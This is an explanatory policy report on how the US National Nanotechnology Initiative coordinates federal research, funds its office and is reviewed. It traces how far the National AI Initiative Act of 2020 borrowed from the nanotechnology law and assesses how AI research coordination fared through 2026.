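# The National Nanotechnology Initiative as a Model for US National AI Policy

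## What is the National Nanotechnology Initiative, and how does it coordinate research?

The National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) is a United States government programme that coordinates nanotechnology research across 20 federal departments, agencies and commissions. President Bill Clinton announced it in January 2000, and Congress gave it a legal basis in December 2003 with the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (the 2003 Act). The member agencies, rather than the NNI itself, award grants and run laboratories, using their own money. The NNI adds a shared plan, a committee, a small staff and a common set of accounts. The 2003 Act also requires that ethical, legal, environmental and other societal concerns be considered while the technology develops. Congress later gave federal research on artificial intelligence a similar structure in the National Artificial Intelligence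 Initiative Act of 2020 (the AI Initiative Act), so two decades of experience with nanotechnology are relevant to how that newer law might work.

The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026) defines nanotechnology as the understanding and control of matter at dimensions of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, where materials can be stronger, more reactive or better at conducting electricity than they are in bulk. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and a sheet of paper is about 100,000 nanometres thick.

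### Origin

Staff from several agencies began meeting in November 1996 to compare their plans for nanoscale research, according to the Congressional Research Service's December 2015 overview, *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*. The group stayed informal until September 1998, when it became a working group of the National Science and Technology Council, the cabinet-level body through which the President coordinates science policy across the government. The working group's co-chairs were Mihail Roco of the National Science Foundation (NSF), which had started a nanoparticle programme in 1991 at his proposal, and Tom Kalil of the White House National Economic Council.

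Roco (2023), in *National Nanotechnology Initiative at twenty years*, recalls presenting the idea at the White House on 10 March 1999 on behalf of eight departments and agencies. Kalil had helped to organise the event, a competition for a new presidential research programme. The working group finished a first draft of its plan that August. Clinton announced the initiative in January 2000 at the California Institute of Technology, where the physicist Richard Feynman had spoken in 1959 about controlling matter atom by atom. Congress provided $464 million to eight agencies for fiscal year 2001, the NNI's first.

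The NNI survived the change of president, and from 2003 George W. Bush's administration listed nanotechnology among a few research priorities in the annual memo that guides agencies as they draw up their budgets. Celia Merzbacher describes this in "National Nanotechnology Initiative: A Model for Advancing Revolutionary Technologies", a chapter of Norris and Friedersdorf's *Women in Nanotechnology* (2020). Merzbacher worked from 2003 to 2008 at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which oversees the NNI, and publicly argued for the initiative in *Fostering Interdisciplinary R&D in the National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2006), a talk to the Washington Academy of Sciences. The chapter is therefore an insider's account, and is more useful for understanding how the NNI operates than for judging whether it succeeded.

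The House passed the 2003 Act by 405 votes to 19, the Senate passed it by unanimous consent, and Bush signed it on 3 December 2003. Its drafters modelled much of it on NITRD, the older federal programme for computing and networking research. Much of what the law required was already happening by then. The Act creates a "National Nanotechnology Program" and authorizes money for only five agencies, leaving out the Department of Defense and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), two of the largest funders. The executive branch kept the name NNI for the wider effort that includes them.

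### The committee and its office

Under the 2003 Act, the National Science and Technology Council oversees the programme, either itself or through a subgroup. That subgroup is the Subcommittee on Nanoscale Science, Engineering, and Technology, a standing interagency committee whose members plan research together but cannot give orders to one another's agencies. OSTP supplies one co-chair and an agency supplies the other. The agency seat rotates so that no single agency seems to own the initiative, and the Department of Energy holds it in 2026. According to Merzbacher's chapter, most representatives do this work on top of a full-time job.

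The subcommittee sets goals, writes the strategic plan, and proposes a coordinated budget to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that assembles the President's budget request. It must also identify research areas that the agencies neglect and "address such research areas". That last duty is hard because the Act gives the subcommittee no research money. It can fill a gap only if an agency agrees to pay.

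Only 12 of the 20 members reported any nanotechnology spending in 2024. Others take part because they regulate products, set workplace rules or handle trade. For example, the Patent and Trademark Office used its membership to follow the research and prepare for a surge of patent applications, and in 2004 it created a separate class for nanotechnology patents. In 2003, the subcommittee formed a working group on environmental and health implications, which brings together the agencies that fund safety research and those that write the rules.

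The subcommittee's staff work falls to the National Nanotechnology Coordination Office. The agencies set the office up in 2001 through a memorandum of understanding, mainly to help them coordinate with one another, and the 2003 Act then gave it four tasks:

- technical and administrative support for the council and for an outside advisory panel;
- a point of contact on federal nanotechnology work for universities, companies, states and citizen groups;
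- public outreach;
- promoting early use of the results by agencies and by industry.

The National Nanotechnology Coordination Office prepares planning and budget documents and maintains the initiative's website, but it does not choose research projects. According to that website, the office's director and deputy director are on loan from a federal agency. Both are appointed by, and report to, the White House official who co-chairs the council's Committee on Technology.

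### Plans, reports and reviews

The NNI's strategic plan sets its goals. The first plan, in 2004, had four goals: a world-class research programme, the transfer of results into products, a supply of equipment and trained people, and responsible development. The 2021 plan has five because it makes infrastructure a separate goal from education and the workforce.

Each of the five goals now has a matching program component area, a category agencies use to report their spending. In 2024, agencies reported $1,059.6 million for foundational research; $857.3 million for applications, devices and systems; $250.9 million for infrastructure and instruments; $53.9 million for responsible development; and $26.6 million for education and workforce. Each category includes spending from several agencies. The Department of Energy, which runs large shared facilities, reported almost two thirds of the infrastructure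 money, while the Environmental Protection Agency reported all of its $4.3 million under responsible development.

These figures reach Congress in an annual report. By law, the report must give each agency's budget for the current and coming years, broken down by program component area, with separate figures for work on societal concerns. It must also assess progress towards the goals and how far the programme has adopted the advisory panel's recommendations. The 2003 Act makes the report due when the President submits the budget request. The latest report was almost a year late. The President submitted the 2026 request on 2 May 2025, but the National Science and Technology Council dated its supplement April 2026, when that fiscal year was more than half over. Members of Congress therefore could not have used it to find the nanotechnology total while they were deciding on the request.

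Two outside bodies review the programme. One is an advisory panel, mainly of people from universities and industry, which assesses the programme's management, the balance of its funding and its attention to societal concerns. Bush gave this job in 2004 to an existing group, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, and the Obama and first Trump administrations did the same. The other is the National Academies, the private body that advises the government on science, which carries out a longer evaluation. The law lists 13 topics for that evaluation, from technical accomplishments to the performance of the coordination office.

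Congress originally set short intervals for all of this, then lengthened them in the American Innovation and Competitiveness Act, which became law in January 2017. The current text of the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2023) contains the longer intervals.

| Requirement | 2003 Act | Since 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress | every year | every year |
| Strategic plan | every 3 years | every 5 years |
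| Advisory panel's assessment | at least every 2 years | every 4 years |
| National Academies' evaluation | every 3 years | every 4 years |

In exchange, the amended law now requires the strategic plan to state near-term and long-term objectives, a schedule for the near-term ones, and the metrics for judging progress on both.

The evaluations have come slightly less often than the law provides. The National Academies' *Quadrennial Review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative (2025)* (2025) lists earlier reviews in 2002 (before the Act), 2006, 2009, 2013, 2016 and 2020. Merzbacher's chapter argues that the 13 compulsory topics leave a committee too little time for anything else that might help the programme. The 2025 committee had a narrower brief and concentrated on research infrastructure, although the 13 topics are still in the statute.

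### A budget without a fund

The NNI's budget is a crosscut, the sum of what each agency reports spending on nanotechnology from its own budget. The initiative has no Treasury account of its own. Each agency works out its nanotechnology spending as part of its ordinary budget. The Office of Management and Budget reviews and revises the figures, which then go to Congress in the President's budget request. Congress appropriates money to each agency separately, and officials add up the nanotechnology portions only afterwards.

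The dollar figures in the 2003 Act were authorizations. An authorization permits a programme and may set a spending level, but the money comes from an appropriation. The Act authorized about $3.68 billion for five agencies over fiscal years 2005 to 2008. Those agencies reported spending about $2.9 billion over the period, according to figures collected by the Congressional Research Service. Authorized and reported spending were only loosely connected, as fiscal year 2008 shows.

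| Agency | Authorization for 2008 ($ million) | Reported spending in 2008 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | 476.0 | 408.6 |
| Department of Energy | 415.0 | 244.7 |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology | 84.0 | 85.6 |
| NASA | 42.3 | 17.4 |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 6.8 | 12.1 |
| Department of Defense | none in the Act | 460.4 |
| National Institutes of Health | none in the Act | 304.5 |

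The Department of Energy received far less than the Act authorized, and the largest spender had no authorization in the Act. Funding continued after the authorizations expired. Congress had not renewed them by 2015, despite several attempts, but the crosscut still rose to $1,912.8 million in 2010 before falling to about $1.5 billion in 2015. The committee, the office and the reviews also continued, because most of the Act's other provisions have no expiry date.

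The crosscut came to $2,248.3 million in 2024 and an estimated $2,122.4 million in 2025. For 2026 the President requested $1,449.1 million, about 32% less than the 2025 estimate. Including that request, the National Science and Technology Council puts the total since 2001 at nearly $47 billion. Under the request, NSF's nanotechnology spending would fall from $403.9 million to $131.1 million, while that of the Department of War (the Department of Defense in earlier reports) would rise from $360.7 million to $394.2 million. The subcommittee can propose a better balance to the Office of Management and Budget, but it cannot move money between agencies.

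The accuracy of a crosscut also depends on how agencies count their nanotechnology spending, which is hard to separate from other spending. NSF has to decide which of its grants qualify. A laboratory may have projects that are only partly nanotechnology, and the military funds whatever meets a need, whether or not it is nanoscale. Each agency has its own method, which it has to apply consistently for its figures to be comparable from year to year.

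Changes in which programs are counted can affect reported NNI spending more than changes in the research itself. NASA reported $11.6 million in 2022, according to a table reprinted by the National Academies, and $80.1 million in 2024. At least part of that increase came from including Science Mission Directorate work that NASA had previously left out. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, a health agency, made $2.9 billion in supplemental nanotechnology investments in 2020. That is more than the whole crosscut for 2024, but the council's chart of spending over time leaves it out. The reported trend in NNI spending over two decades is therefore probably approximate.

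### Who pays for the coordination office

The coordination office does need actual cash, and the agencies share the cost. Eight of them signed the memorandum under which they pay, and in 2013 they provided $3.0 million, which also had to cover the National Academies' review. In principle each contributes in proportion to its nanotechnology budget:

agency's contribution = office budget × (agency's nanotechnology budget ÷ total nanotechnology budget of the signatories)

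Take a hypothetical office budget of $3 million and the 2024 crosscut. NSF's $453.0 million was about 20% of the total, so NSF would owe about $0.6 million. (This simplifies a little. The real formula uses the amounts in the President's request, and only those of the signatories.)

The arrangement is attractive because the agencies with the most nanotechnology research pay the most, and each agency that pays has a reason to want something useful from the office. But the office has to deal with several agencies' contracting departments to collect a fairly small sum, which Merzbacher's chapter describes as time-consuming for both sides.

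The formula also rewards an agency for counting less of its work as nanotechnology. Suppose NSF leaves out $50 million of grants that are only partly about nanotechnology. Its own figure falls to $403.0 million and the crosscut to $2,198.3 million. NSF's share drops to 18.3%, and its bill falls from about $604,000 to about $550,000. NSF saves about $54,000 without cancelling any grants, and the other agencies have to make up the difference. The national total also understates the research by $50 million.

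It is unclear how much this incentive matters in practice. Merzbacher says the formula could encourage undercounting but names no agency that has done it. A saving of $54,000 is trivial beside a research portfolio of $453 million, and an agency that wants credit for following a White House priority has a motive to count generously instead. The incentive probably has the most effect on borderline projects, where an official could justify either counting the project or leaving it out, and leaving it out saves money and paperwork.

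## How much of the AI Initiative Act comes from the nanotechnology law?

The AI Initiative Act has the same main parts as the 2003 nanotechnology law, and some of its phrases probably come from it. Most of that wording reached the AI law through later bills, especially the 2018 quantum research law and a House bill on engineering biology. Congress also added several provisions that the NNI never had, and it did not require the regular outside evaluation that the NNI gets. The two laws are connected, but calling the nanotechnology law "the template" for the AI law overstates how closely.

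### The two laws side by side

The *National AI Initiative Act* (2021) is Division E of the defence bill for fiscal year 2021. Its Title LI sets up the initiative, and later titles deal with research institutes and particular agencies. The table compares the Act with the 2003 nanotechnology Act as Congress first passed it, before the 2017 changes to the reporting intervals.

| Feature | 2003 Act | AI Initiative Act |
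|---|---|---|
| Purposes | No separate list, but activities include "ensuring United States global leadership" (§2(b)(5)) | "ensure continued United States leadership"; trustworthy AI; the workforce; coordination with defence and intelligence (§5101(a)) |
| President's duty | "shall implement a National Nanotechnology Program" (§2(a)) | "shall establish and implement an initiative" (§5101(a)) |
| Coordination office | "technical and administrative support"; "point of contact" (§3(a)) | The same two phrases (§5102(b)) |
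| Interagency committee | The National Science and Technology Council or its subgroup (§2(c)) | A committee that OSTP sets up through the same council (§5103(a)) |
| Strategic plan | Within 12 months, then every 3 years (§2(c)(4)) | Within 2 years, then at least every 3 years (§5103(d)(2)) |
| Annual budget report | With the budget request; by agency and program component area; analyses progress (§2(d)) | Within 90 days after the request; a "summarized budget" (§5103(e)) |
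| Advisory committee | President establishes or designates it; reports at least every 2 years (§4) | Secretary of Commerce appoints it; reports at least every 3 years (§5104) |
| Centres or institutes | "interdisciplinary nanotechnology research centers" (§2(b)(4)); two specialised centres (§9) | "interdisciplinary artificial intelligence research institutes" (§5101(b)(7)), with renewable five-year awards (§5201) |
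| Outside review | National Academies, every 3 years (§5) | One study, on the workforce only (§5105) |
| Public input | "citizens' panels, consensus conferences, and educational events" (§2(b)(10)(D)) | Outreach "to ensure public input is taken into account" (§5101(b)(5)) |
| Authorized sums | Five agencies, fiscal 2005 to 2008 (§6) | Agency by agency; for standards work, $64.0 million in 2021 rising to $93.7 million in 2025 (§5301) |
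| Expiry | No general end date | Initiative ends on 1 January 2031 (§5101(e)) |

Many of these matches are weak evidence of copying, because almost any law that coordinates research across agencies will need a committee, a plan and a budget report.

### What Congress did differently for AI

Much of the enacted text comes from H.R. 6216, the *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020), which Eddie Bernice Johnson of Texas introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in March 2020. Comparing the bill with the final law shows which departures from the nanotechnology law were there from the start and which Congress added later.

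The AI Initiative Act's provisions on schools and workers were in the bill from the start. The 2003 Act treats education mainly as a way to supply specialists, and provides for training for "researchers and professionals" (§2(b)(9)). The AI Initiative Act extends to school pupils, career and technical education, and the general public (§5101(b)(2)). It also commissions a National Academies study of AI's effects on jobs across the economy, due within two years. The findings at the start of H.R. 6216 justify the wider scope on the grounds that AI might "transform every sector" of the economy and society.

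Both laws give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) work, but the tasks differ. For nanotechnology, NIST was to study measurement, reliability, process control and manufacturing (§7(a)), which are problems for companies trying to make a new material consistently. For AI, Congress asked NIST for technical standards, ways to test systems and training data for bias, and a risk management framework within two years (§5301). The framework is voluntary and must not require anyone to use a specific product. H.R. 6216's findings include a lack of standards and benchmarks for judging AI systems before and after deployment.

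The final law added limits on intelligence matters that were not in H.R. 6216. That bill gave the Department of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence seats on the interagency committee, but its definition of "agency head" excluded the head of the Department of Defense. The final law drops that exclusion and makes coordination among civilian, defence and intelligence agencies one of the initiative's four purposes. It also says the initiative "shall not impact sources and methods", and that nobody working under it may direct an intelligence operation or change how information is classified (§5101(c) and (d)). The 2003 Act has no equivalent limits, although it does require coordination with the Defense Department's own nanotechnology programme.

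Congress also added civil rights and disability rights groups to the bill after March 2020. H.R. 6216 called for outreach to "citizen groups and industry". The enacted law adds the rights groups to that clause and to the sections on the AI Initiative Office's outreach and advisory committee membership. The committee must have a subcommittee on law enforcement, whose subjects include bias and government use of facial recognition (§5104(e)). These additions fit a technology that agencies can use to make decisions about individuals, which was seldom a concern with nanomaterials.

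The final law also requires less financial detail than H.R. 6216 would have. The House bill would have required spending figures for every participating agency and an assessment of how agencies were carrying out the strategic plan. The enacted version omits the assessment and requires a breakdown for only six departments and agencies, excluding NASA. Neither the bill nor the law includes program component areas or the duty in §2(c)(8) of the 2003 Act to find and address neglected research areas.

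### Expiry and independent review

The ten-year limit was also added late, since Title I of H.R. 6216 had no end date. The closest precedent is U.S. Congress' *National Quantum Initiative Act* (2018), which coordinates federal research on quantum computing and related technologies. Its initiative ends after 11 years, but the President can continue it if economic or national security needs are found to require it (§105). The AI Initiative Act gives the President no such power, so extending the statutory initiative past 1 January 2031 would take a new law.

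The nanotechnology law's agency authorizations ran out, but its committee, office and reviews did not, whereas the AI Initiative Act sets an end date for its committee and office. Their expiry would not necessarily stop agencies from coordinating, because the NNI ran for more than three years before it had a statute, but it would remove the agencies' legal duty to plan together and report to Congress. NIST's standards work might well continue anyway, because Congress wrote those duties into NIST's own governing statute.

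Title LI does not keep the nanotechnology law's recurring independent review of the whole initiative. The closest equivalent is the advisory committee's report, which is due at least every three years and must cover whether the initiative has met its goals according to the interagency committee's own metrics (§5104(d)(2)). The committee's members bring outside opinions because they come from universities, companies, civil society groups and federal laboratories. But the Secretary of Commerce appoints them, and they also advise the initiative they assess. The National Academies' evaluation of the NNI is more independent, and it is done in addition to an advisory panel's report.

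Title I of H.R. 6216 never contained such a review, so Congress did not cut one from the bill. The part of the quantum law that sets up its initiative has none either, and relies on its advisory committee for "periodic, independent assessments". The AI law's drafters therefore had a recent model in which the advisory committee was already doing this job alone.

### From the computing law to the AI law

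The earliest of these related laws is the High-Performance Computing Act of 1991, which led to NITRD. The drafters of the 2003 nanotechnology law adapted NITRD's structure, so a later law can resemble the nanotechnology law simply because both resemble NITRD. Distinctive wording is therefore better evidence of borrowing than structure is, especially when a phrase appears in some of the later texts but not others.

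The quantum law is an intermediate step between the nanotechnology law and the AI Initiative Act. It has a coordination office, a subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Council and an advisory committee. The final version also requires the subcommittee to propose a budget that ensures "an appropriate level of research effort", a phrase that appears in §2(c)(5) of the 2003 nanotechnology law. The *National Quantum Initiative Act* that the U.S. House of Representatives first passed had no such clause. Someone evidently added it later from the nanotechnology law or a closely related text.

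Two AI bills followed in 2019. In April, Daniel Lipinski and Tom Reed introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *GrAITR Act* (2019), short for Growing Artificial Intelligence Through Research. On 21 May, Senator Martin Heinrich introduced S. 1558, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act* (2019). The bills were similar and differed mostly in funding. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP) bill summary *Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act*, the Senate bill recommended $300 million a year for the Department of Energy and $40 million for NIST, while the House bill recommended $225 million and $90 million. Heinrich also drafted his bill as an amendment to the next defence bill, and the AI Initiative Act eventually passed as part of a defence bill.

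The GrAITR Act seems to have been assembled from two sources. Its section on the interagency committee closely follows the House quantum bill, with the same three committee chairs, the same timetable of two five-year plans, and nearly the same list of agencies. The section also requires the committee to set priorities consistent with "the goals in section 3", but section 3 of the GrAITR Act contains only definitions, while the quantum bill lists its purposes there. The most likely explanation is that the drafters reused the quantum text and kept its numbering, though the reference could also be left over from an earlier draft of their own.

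The sections on the office and the advisory committee resemble the nanotechnology law instead. Within 90 days, OSTP was to report on the money the office needed, whether existing ways to fund it were adequate, and the steps taken to keep that funding stable. Those three items repeat §3(c) of the 2003 Act word for word, and the quantum law has nothing like them. The GrAITR Act also requires its advisory committee to judge the funding of "Initiative component areas", but the sections that set up the initiative do not create any. The committee's report is due four years after "the most recent assessment", although a new committee would have no earlier assessment to count from. That deadline would suit the NNI's panel, which had been assessing its programme for years and had moved to a four-year cycle in 2017.

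H.R. 6216 drew on a third text, a bill on engineering biology that the House passed in December 2019. Engineering biology is the use of engineering methods to design biological systems. Johnson again sponsored the bill, and the Congressional Record's *Engineering Biology Research and Development Act of 2019* (2019) gives its full text. It creates an "Initiative Coordination Office". H.R. 6216 calls its own office the "Initiative Office", except in one sentence about funding, which uses "Initiative Coordination Office" without defining it and is nearly identical to a sentence in the biology bill. The mistake became law and is still in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative*, at §9412(c).

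One clause that moved between these texts makes the coordination office a "point of contact" for government bodies, industry, universities and professional societies. Each text then adds to that list.

| Text | End of the list |
|---|---|
| 2003 Act, §3(a)(2) | "State nanotechnology programs, interested citizen groups, and others" |
| House quantum bill, 2018, §102(b)(3) | "State governments, and others" |
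| Quantum law, December 2018, §102(b)(3) | "State governments, and such other persons as the Coordination Office considers appropriate" |
| GrAITR Act, April 2019, §102(b)(2) | "State artificial intelligence programs, interested citizen groups, and others" |
| Engineering biology bill, December 2019, §5(c)(1)(B) | "State governments, interested citizen groups, and others" |
| H.R. 6216, March 2020, §102(b)(2) | "State governments, and such other persons as the Initiative Office considers appropriate" |
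| AI Initiative Act, January 2021, §5102(b)(2) | Same as H.R. 6216 |

The GrAITR Act uses the nanotechnology version of this part with the subject changed, but the enacted AI law uses the quantum version. This part of the final text therefore did not come from the GrAITR Act, the bill that copied the nanotechnology law most directly.

### Is there proof of direct borrowing?

The interagency committee's duties provide the best evidence that nanotechnology wording survives in the enacted law. The committee's plan must support "long-term funding for interdisciplinary" research (§5103(d)(2)(B)), and the committee must consider the views of "academic, State, industry, and other appropriate groups" (§5103(d)(4)). It must also plan for research on "ethical, legal, environmental" and other societal issues. All three phrases appear in the 2003 Act, the engineering biology bill and H.R. 6216, but not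 in the part of the quantum law that sets up its initiative. They probably reached the enacted law through the biology bill. Some could be older than 2003, since the nanotechnology drafters were adapting NITRD.

The biology bill's own borrowing from the nanotechnology law is easier to establish. The bill calls for "regular and ongoing public discussions" through "workshops, consensus conferences, and educational events". The 2003 Act has the same sentence with "citizens' panels" in place of "workshops". Consensus conferences, in which lay people question experts and write a joint opinion, are unusual in a research statute, so two drafters are unlikely to have arrived at that list separately.

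Johnson also knew the nanotechnology law well. In March 2014 she introduced a science bill that would have reauthorized the NNI (Bergeson, 2014, *America Competes Reauthorization Act Would Reauthorize NNI*). Less than a year later she and James Sensenbrenner introduced the first engineering biology bill. Her committee, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, kept revising that bill for years, according to its report on a later version, *Bioeconomy Research and Development Act of 2021* (2022). That later version also took text from the AI Initiative Act, repeating its requirement for "an agreed summary of contributions from each agency" to the coordination office. The committee seems to have had a standard template for initiative laws, which it changed slightly each time.

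All of this is inferred from the bills' wording and sponsorship. A sponsor's statement that the NNI was the model would be stronger evidence, but it does not appear in the places where one might expect it. The findings in H.R. 6216 do not mention nanotechnology. Neither Johnson nor her Republican co-sponsor Frank Lucas mentioned it when they spoke for the biology bill on the House floor, and neither does the House Science Committee Democrats' 2015 press release, *Ranking Member Johnson and Rep. Sensenbrenner Introduce Bipartisan Engineering Biology Legislation*. The GrAITR Act and Heinrich's amendment, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act*, name NITRD, not the NNI, as the existing programme through which the President should act.

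Some of the AI law also came from AI work already under way rather than from earlier statutes. Both 2019 bills state that several committees were already working on overlapping AI tasks, and call for a simpler structure. When the White House set up the AI Initiative Office, its announcement said the Act had "codified into law and expanded many existing AI policies". Congress was partly giving that work a legal basis, as it had done for nanotechnology in 2003.

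The AI law inherited mostly the provisions that all these initiatives share. Later legislation dropped or weakened the more unusual parts of the nanotechnology law. The quantum law had already omitted the National Academies' review. The biology bill replaced the citizens' panels with workshops, H.R. 6216 replaced those with "conferences and educational events", and the enacted AI law requires the office only to conduct "regular public outreach".

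## Did coordination work for nanotechnology, and has it worked for AI?

Coordination probably helped nanotechnology most where a few agencies shared a specific goal or a set of laboratories. Outside reviewers found much less evidence that it shaped the rest of the research, and nobody knows how much of the field's growth it caused. The AI effort has a weaker record so far. By late 2026, its annual report had come out most of a year late, its advisory committee seemed dormant, and the President had given a prominent coordinating role to officials outside OSTP.

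### What reviewers of the NNI found

The National Research Council's *Triennial Review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2013) found that the range of research and the agencies' different missions made it "difficult and impractical" for the interagency subcommittee to coordinate the whole programme.

The committee saw more promise in the "signature initiatives", joint programmes that agencies had begun in 2011 on narrower subjects. The first three covered solar energy, manufacturing and nanoelectronics, and made up about a sixth of the proposed 2013 budget. Two more followed in 2012. The committee judged all five by comparing their planning papers with the Government Accountability Office (GAO)'s list of what a good strategy contains. The GAO audits federal programmes for Congress. Every paper defined its problem well, but none dealt fully with resources or with how the agencies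 would combine their work.

The solar initiative had a good technical plan and very little coordination. Its paper set a target of 28% efficiency for a simple silicon cell, when the best cell had reached 25%. But its representative could name only one example of agencies working together, a joint call for proposals from NSF and the Department of Energy. The manufacturing initiative was much better coordinated. Its members talked regularly, each agency had a defined job on each project, and the Department of Agriculture had already installed a pilot plant for wood-based nanomaterials in Wisconsin.

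The nanoelectronics initiative also benefited from growing out of an existing partnership between chip companies, NSF and NIST. The companies wanted a successor to the silicon transistor and helped pay for research at 57 universities. University researchers and industrial scientists reviewed each project together at least once a year.

This is mostly evidence about planning, because the committee relied on strategy papers and presentations. These can show whether agencies talk to one another, but not whether the research improved as a result.

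A later committee was more positive about coordination. In *Findings, Recommendations, and Implementations*, a chapter of the National Academies' 2020 review, the committee wrote that the NNI had coordinated the agencies with "considerable effectiveness" on about $3 million a year. It recommended continuing the initiative under a new name and with significant changes to how it sets priorities and operates.

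Some of the committee's findings count against that praise. The committee "struggled to discover any evidence" that the NNI compared its research with national priorities each year, and linked this to the "weak" coordination among independent agencies. It could not get data from the coordination office on the results of commercialization efforts, although the 2013 review had asked for better data. StatNano, a website based in Iran, often had more complete information for industry than the NNI's sites.

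The 2020 committee had better evidence for the value of shared laboratories. More than 13,000 people used NSF's national network of nanotechnology facilities in 2018, including users from over 900 companies. Few small firms could afford their own electron microscopes and fabrication tools, especially since this equipment can become outdated in five to seven years.

The National Academies' *Quadrennial Review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2025) dealt mainly with these facilities. It recommended that Congress reauthorize the NNI as the "National Nanotechnology Infrastructure" and focus the coordination office on renewing and expanding them. It also called for the office to take a census of accessible facilities and publish a map of them, which suggests that no complete list existed after more than two decades. The National Science and Technology Council wrote in April 2026 that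 the recommendations were still under consideration.

The coordination office and NSF sponsored the 2025 review, and the committee's task was to find ways to improve the NNI's value. The review was therefore not a neutral test of whether the initiative should exist. The committee was unlikely to recommend closing it, though it could still criticize how it worked.

### Why nobody can measure the NNI's effect

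Roco, who proposed the NNI at the White House, gives a much more favourable account than the reviewers. He estimates that worldwide revenue from products that depend on nanotechnology rose from about $30 billion in 2000 to $3 trillion in 2020, of which the US share was about $750 billion. He also estimates that 6 million people worldwide worked in nanotechnology by 2020, and finds that the number of scientific papers grew about 11.5 times in two decades.

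These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. The workforce estimate is derived from the revenue estimate, at one worker for every $500,000, so it is not independent evidence. The revenue estimate counts the full value of devices that are competitive because of a nanoscale component. For example, it includes about $350 billion of semiconductors with features smaller than 100 nanometres. Chipmakers had been shrinking transistors for decades before the NNI began, and would probably have reached that scale without it.

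Even perfect industry figures would not isolate the effect of coordination, because federal nanotechnology spending grew at the same time as the agencies began planning together. It rose from $270 million in 2000 to about $1.9 billion in 2010. A good comparison would need a similar country that spent as much on the same research without coordinating it. But about 80 countries had nanotechnology activities by 2005, and the NNI had partly inspired some of them.

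International comparisons are also mixed. By Roco's count, the US share of nanotechnology papers fell from 25% in 2010 to about 13% in 2022. Yet US authors contributed to about 65% of the nanotechnology papers in three leading journals in 2022. Federal policy may not be the main cause of either result. China's growing number of researchers could explain the falling share, and the strength of American universities could explain the lead in top journals.

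The 2020 committee predicted that ending coordination would greatly weaken the country's ability to do large projects across disciplines. That is an expert judgement, and might be right, but it is not a measurement. The case for keeping the coordination office does not need a large effect, however. Its $3 million a year is about 0.13% of the 2024 crosscut, so even a very small improvement in the research would cover the cost. (This leaves out the time of the agency staff who sit on the committee.)

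### Attempts to reauthorize the NNI

Congress kept funding the research but repeatedly failed to renew the law. According to the Congressional Research Service, members introduced bills to amend and reauthorize the 2003 Act in the Congresses of 2007–08, 2009–10 and 2013–14, but none became law. Nobody introduced a comprehensive bill in 2011–12. H.R. 1898, a wider science bill that included another attempt, went to a House subcommittee in August 2015 and had moved no further by that December.

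The NNI's critics also wanted incompatible changes, which may have made agreement harder. Some companies wanted the government to do more to bring inventions to market, while supporters of free markets worried that it was already picking winners. Some environmental groups thought development was moving too fast for safety research to keep up, and at least one wanted a moratorium. The 2017 law that lengthened the review intervals did not reauthorize the program, and the National Academies were still asking Congress to do so in 2025.

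### The AI Initiative Office since 2021

The White House launched the AI Initiative Office in January 2021, in the last days of the first Trump administration. It described the office as the "central hub for Federal coordination and collaboration" in AI research and policymaking. The Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, created in 2018, became the initiative's senior interagency committee.

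Lynne Parker, a computer scientist who had helped set up the office, was its director and also deputy US chief technology officer. Federal News Network reported the following year that she was returning to academia. She returned to government in January 2025 as OSTP's principal deputy director and left again after the administration published its AI Action Plan that July, according to FedScoop's *Lynne Parker exits White House following publication of AI plan*.

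Two outside studies examined whether agencies were meeting their AI obligations in these years. In *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (December 2022), Lawrence, Cui and Ho of Stanford University could publicly verify fewer than 40% of the requirements they checked. In December 2023, GAO found that 15 of the 20 agencies reporting AI uses had given incomplete or inaccurate information about them. Both studies mainly tested compliance with two executive orders and a separate 2020 law on the government's own use of AI. They are evidence that agencies were slow to carry out AI mandates in general, but only indirect evidence about the AI Initiative Act.

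The office still exists in law, but by 2026 it had little public presence. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing paper for a January hearing, credits OSTP with coordinating the initiative and does not mention the office in its account of the Act. The initiative's 2026 annual report comes from the NITRD subcommittee, and its list of abbreviations includes the Act but not the office. Neither document names a director or says how many staff the office has. The office may still do useful work inside OSTP, but it no longer seems to be the hub the White House announced.

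Other people and bodies have taken over much of the visible coordination. The AI Action Plan made a council of agencies' chief AI officers the main venue for coordinating the government's adoption of AI, although MeriTalk could not establish the council's status or membership at the time. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) named Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council among the people who held influence in June 2026.

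In October 2026, President Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, Fortune, 2026). The task force advises on AI strategy and reports directly to the President and the chief of staff, according to GovCIO Media's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*. The other members Trump named come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Department of War and the Office of Personnel Management.

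The task force's work overlaps with the legal duties of the AI Initiative Office. Trump made the task force responsible for relations with consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, infrastructure companies and AI companies. Congress had already made the office the point of contact for many of the same groups. The task force probably has far more influence than a small research office, but the AI Initiative Act does not require the task force to publish a plan or a budget.

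The advisory committee has also gone quiet. It began with 27 members, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee*. On 28 January 2025, eight days after Trump's inauguration, it voted for a draft report with ten priorities for the new administration, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025).

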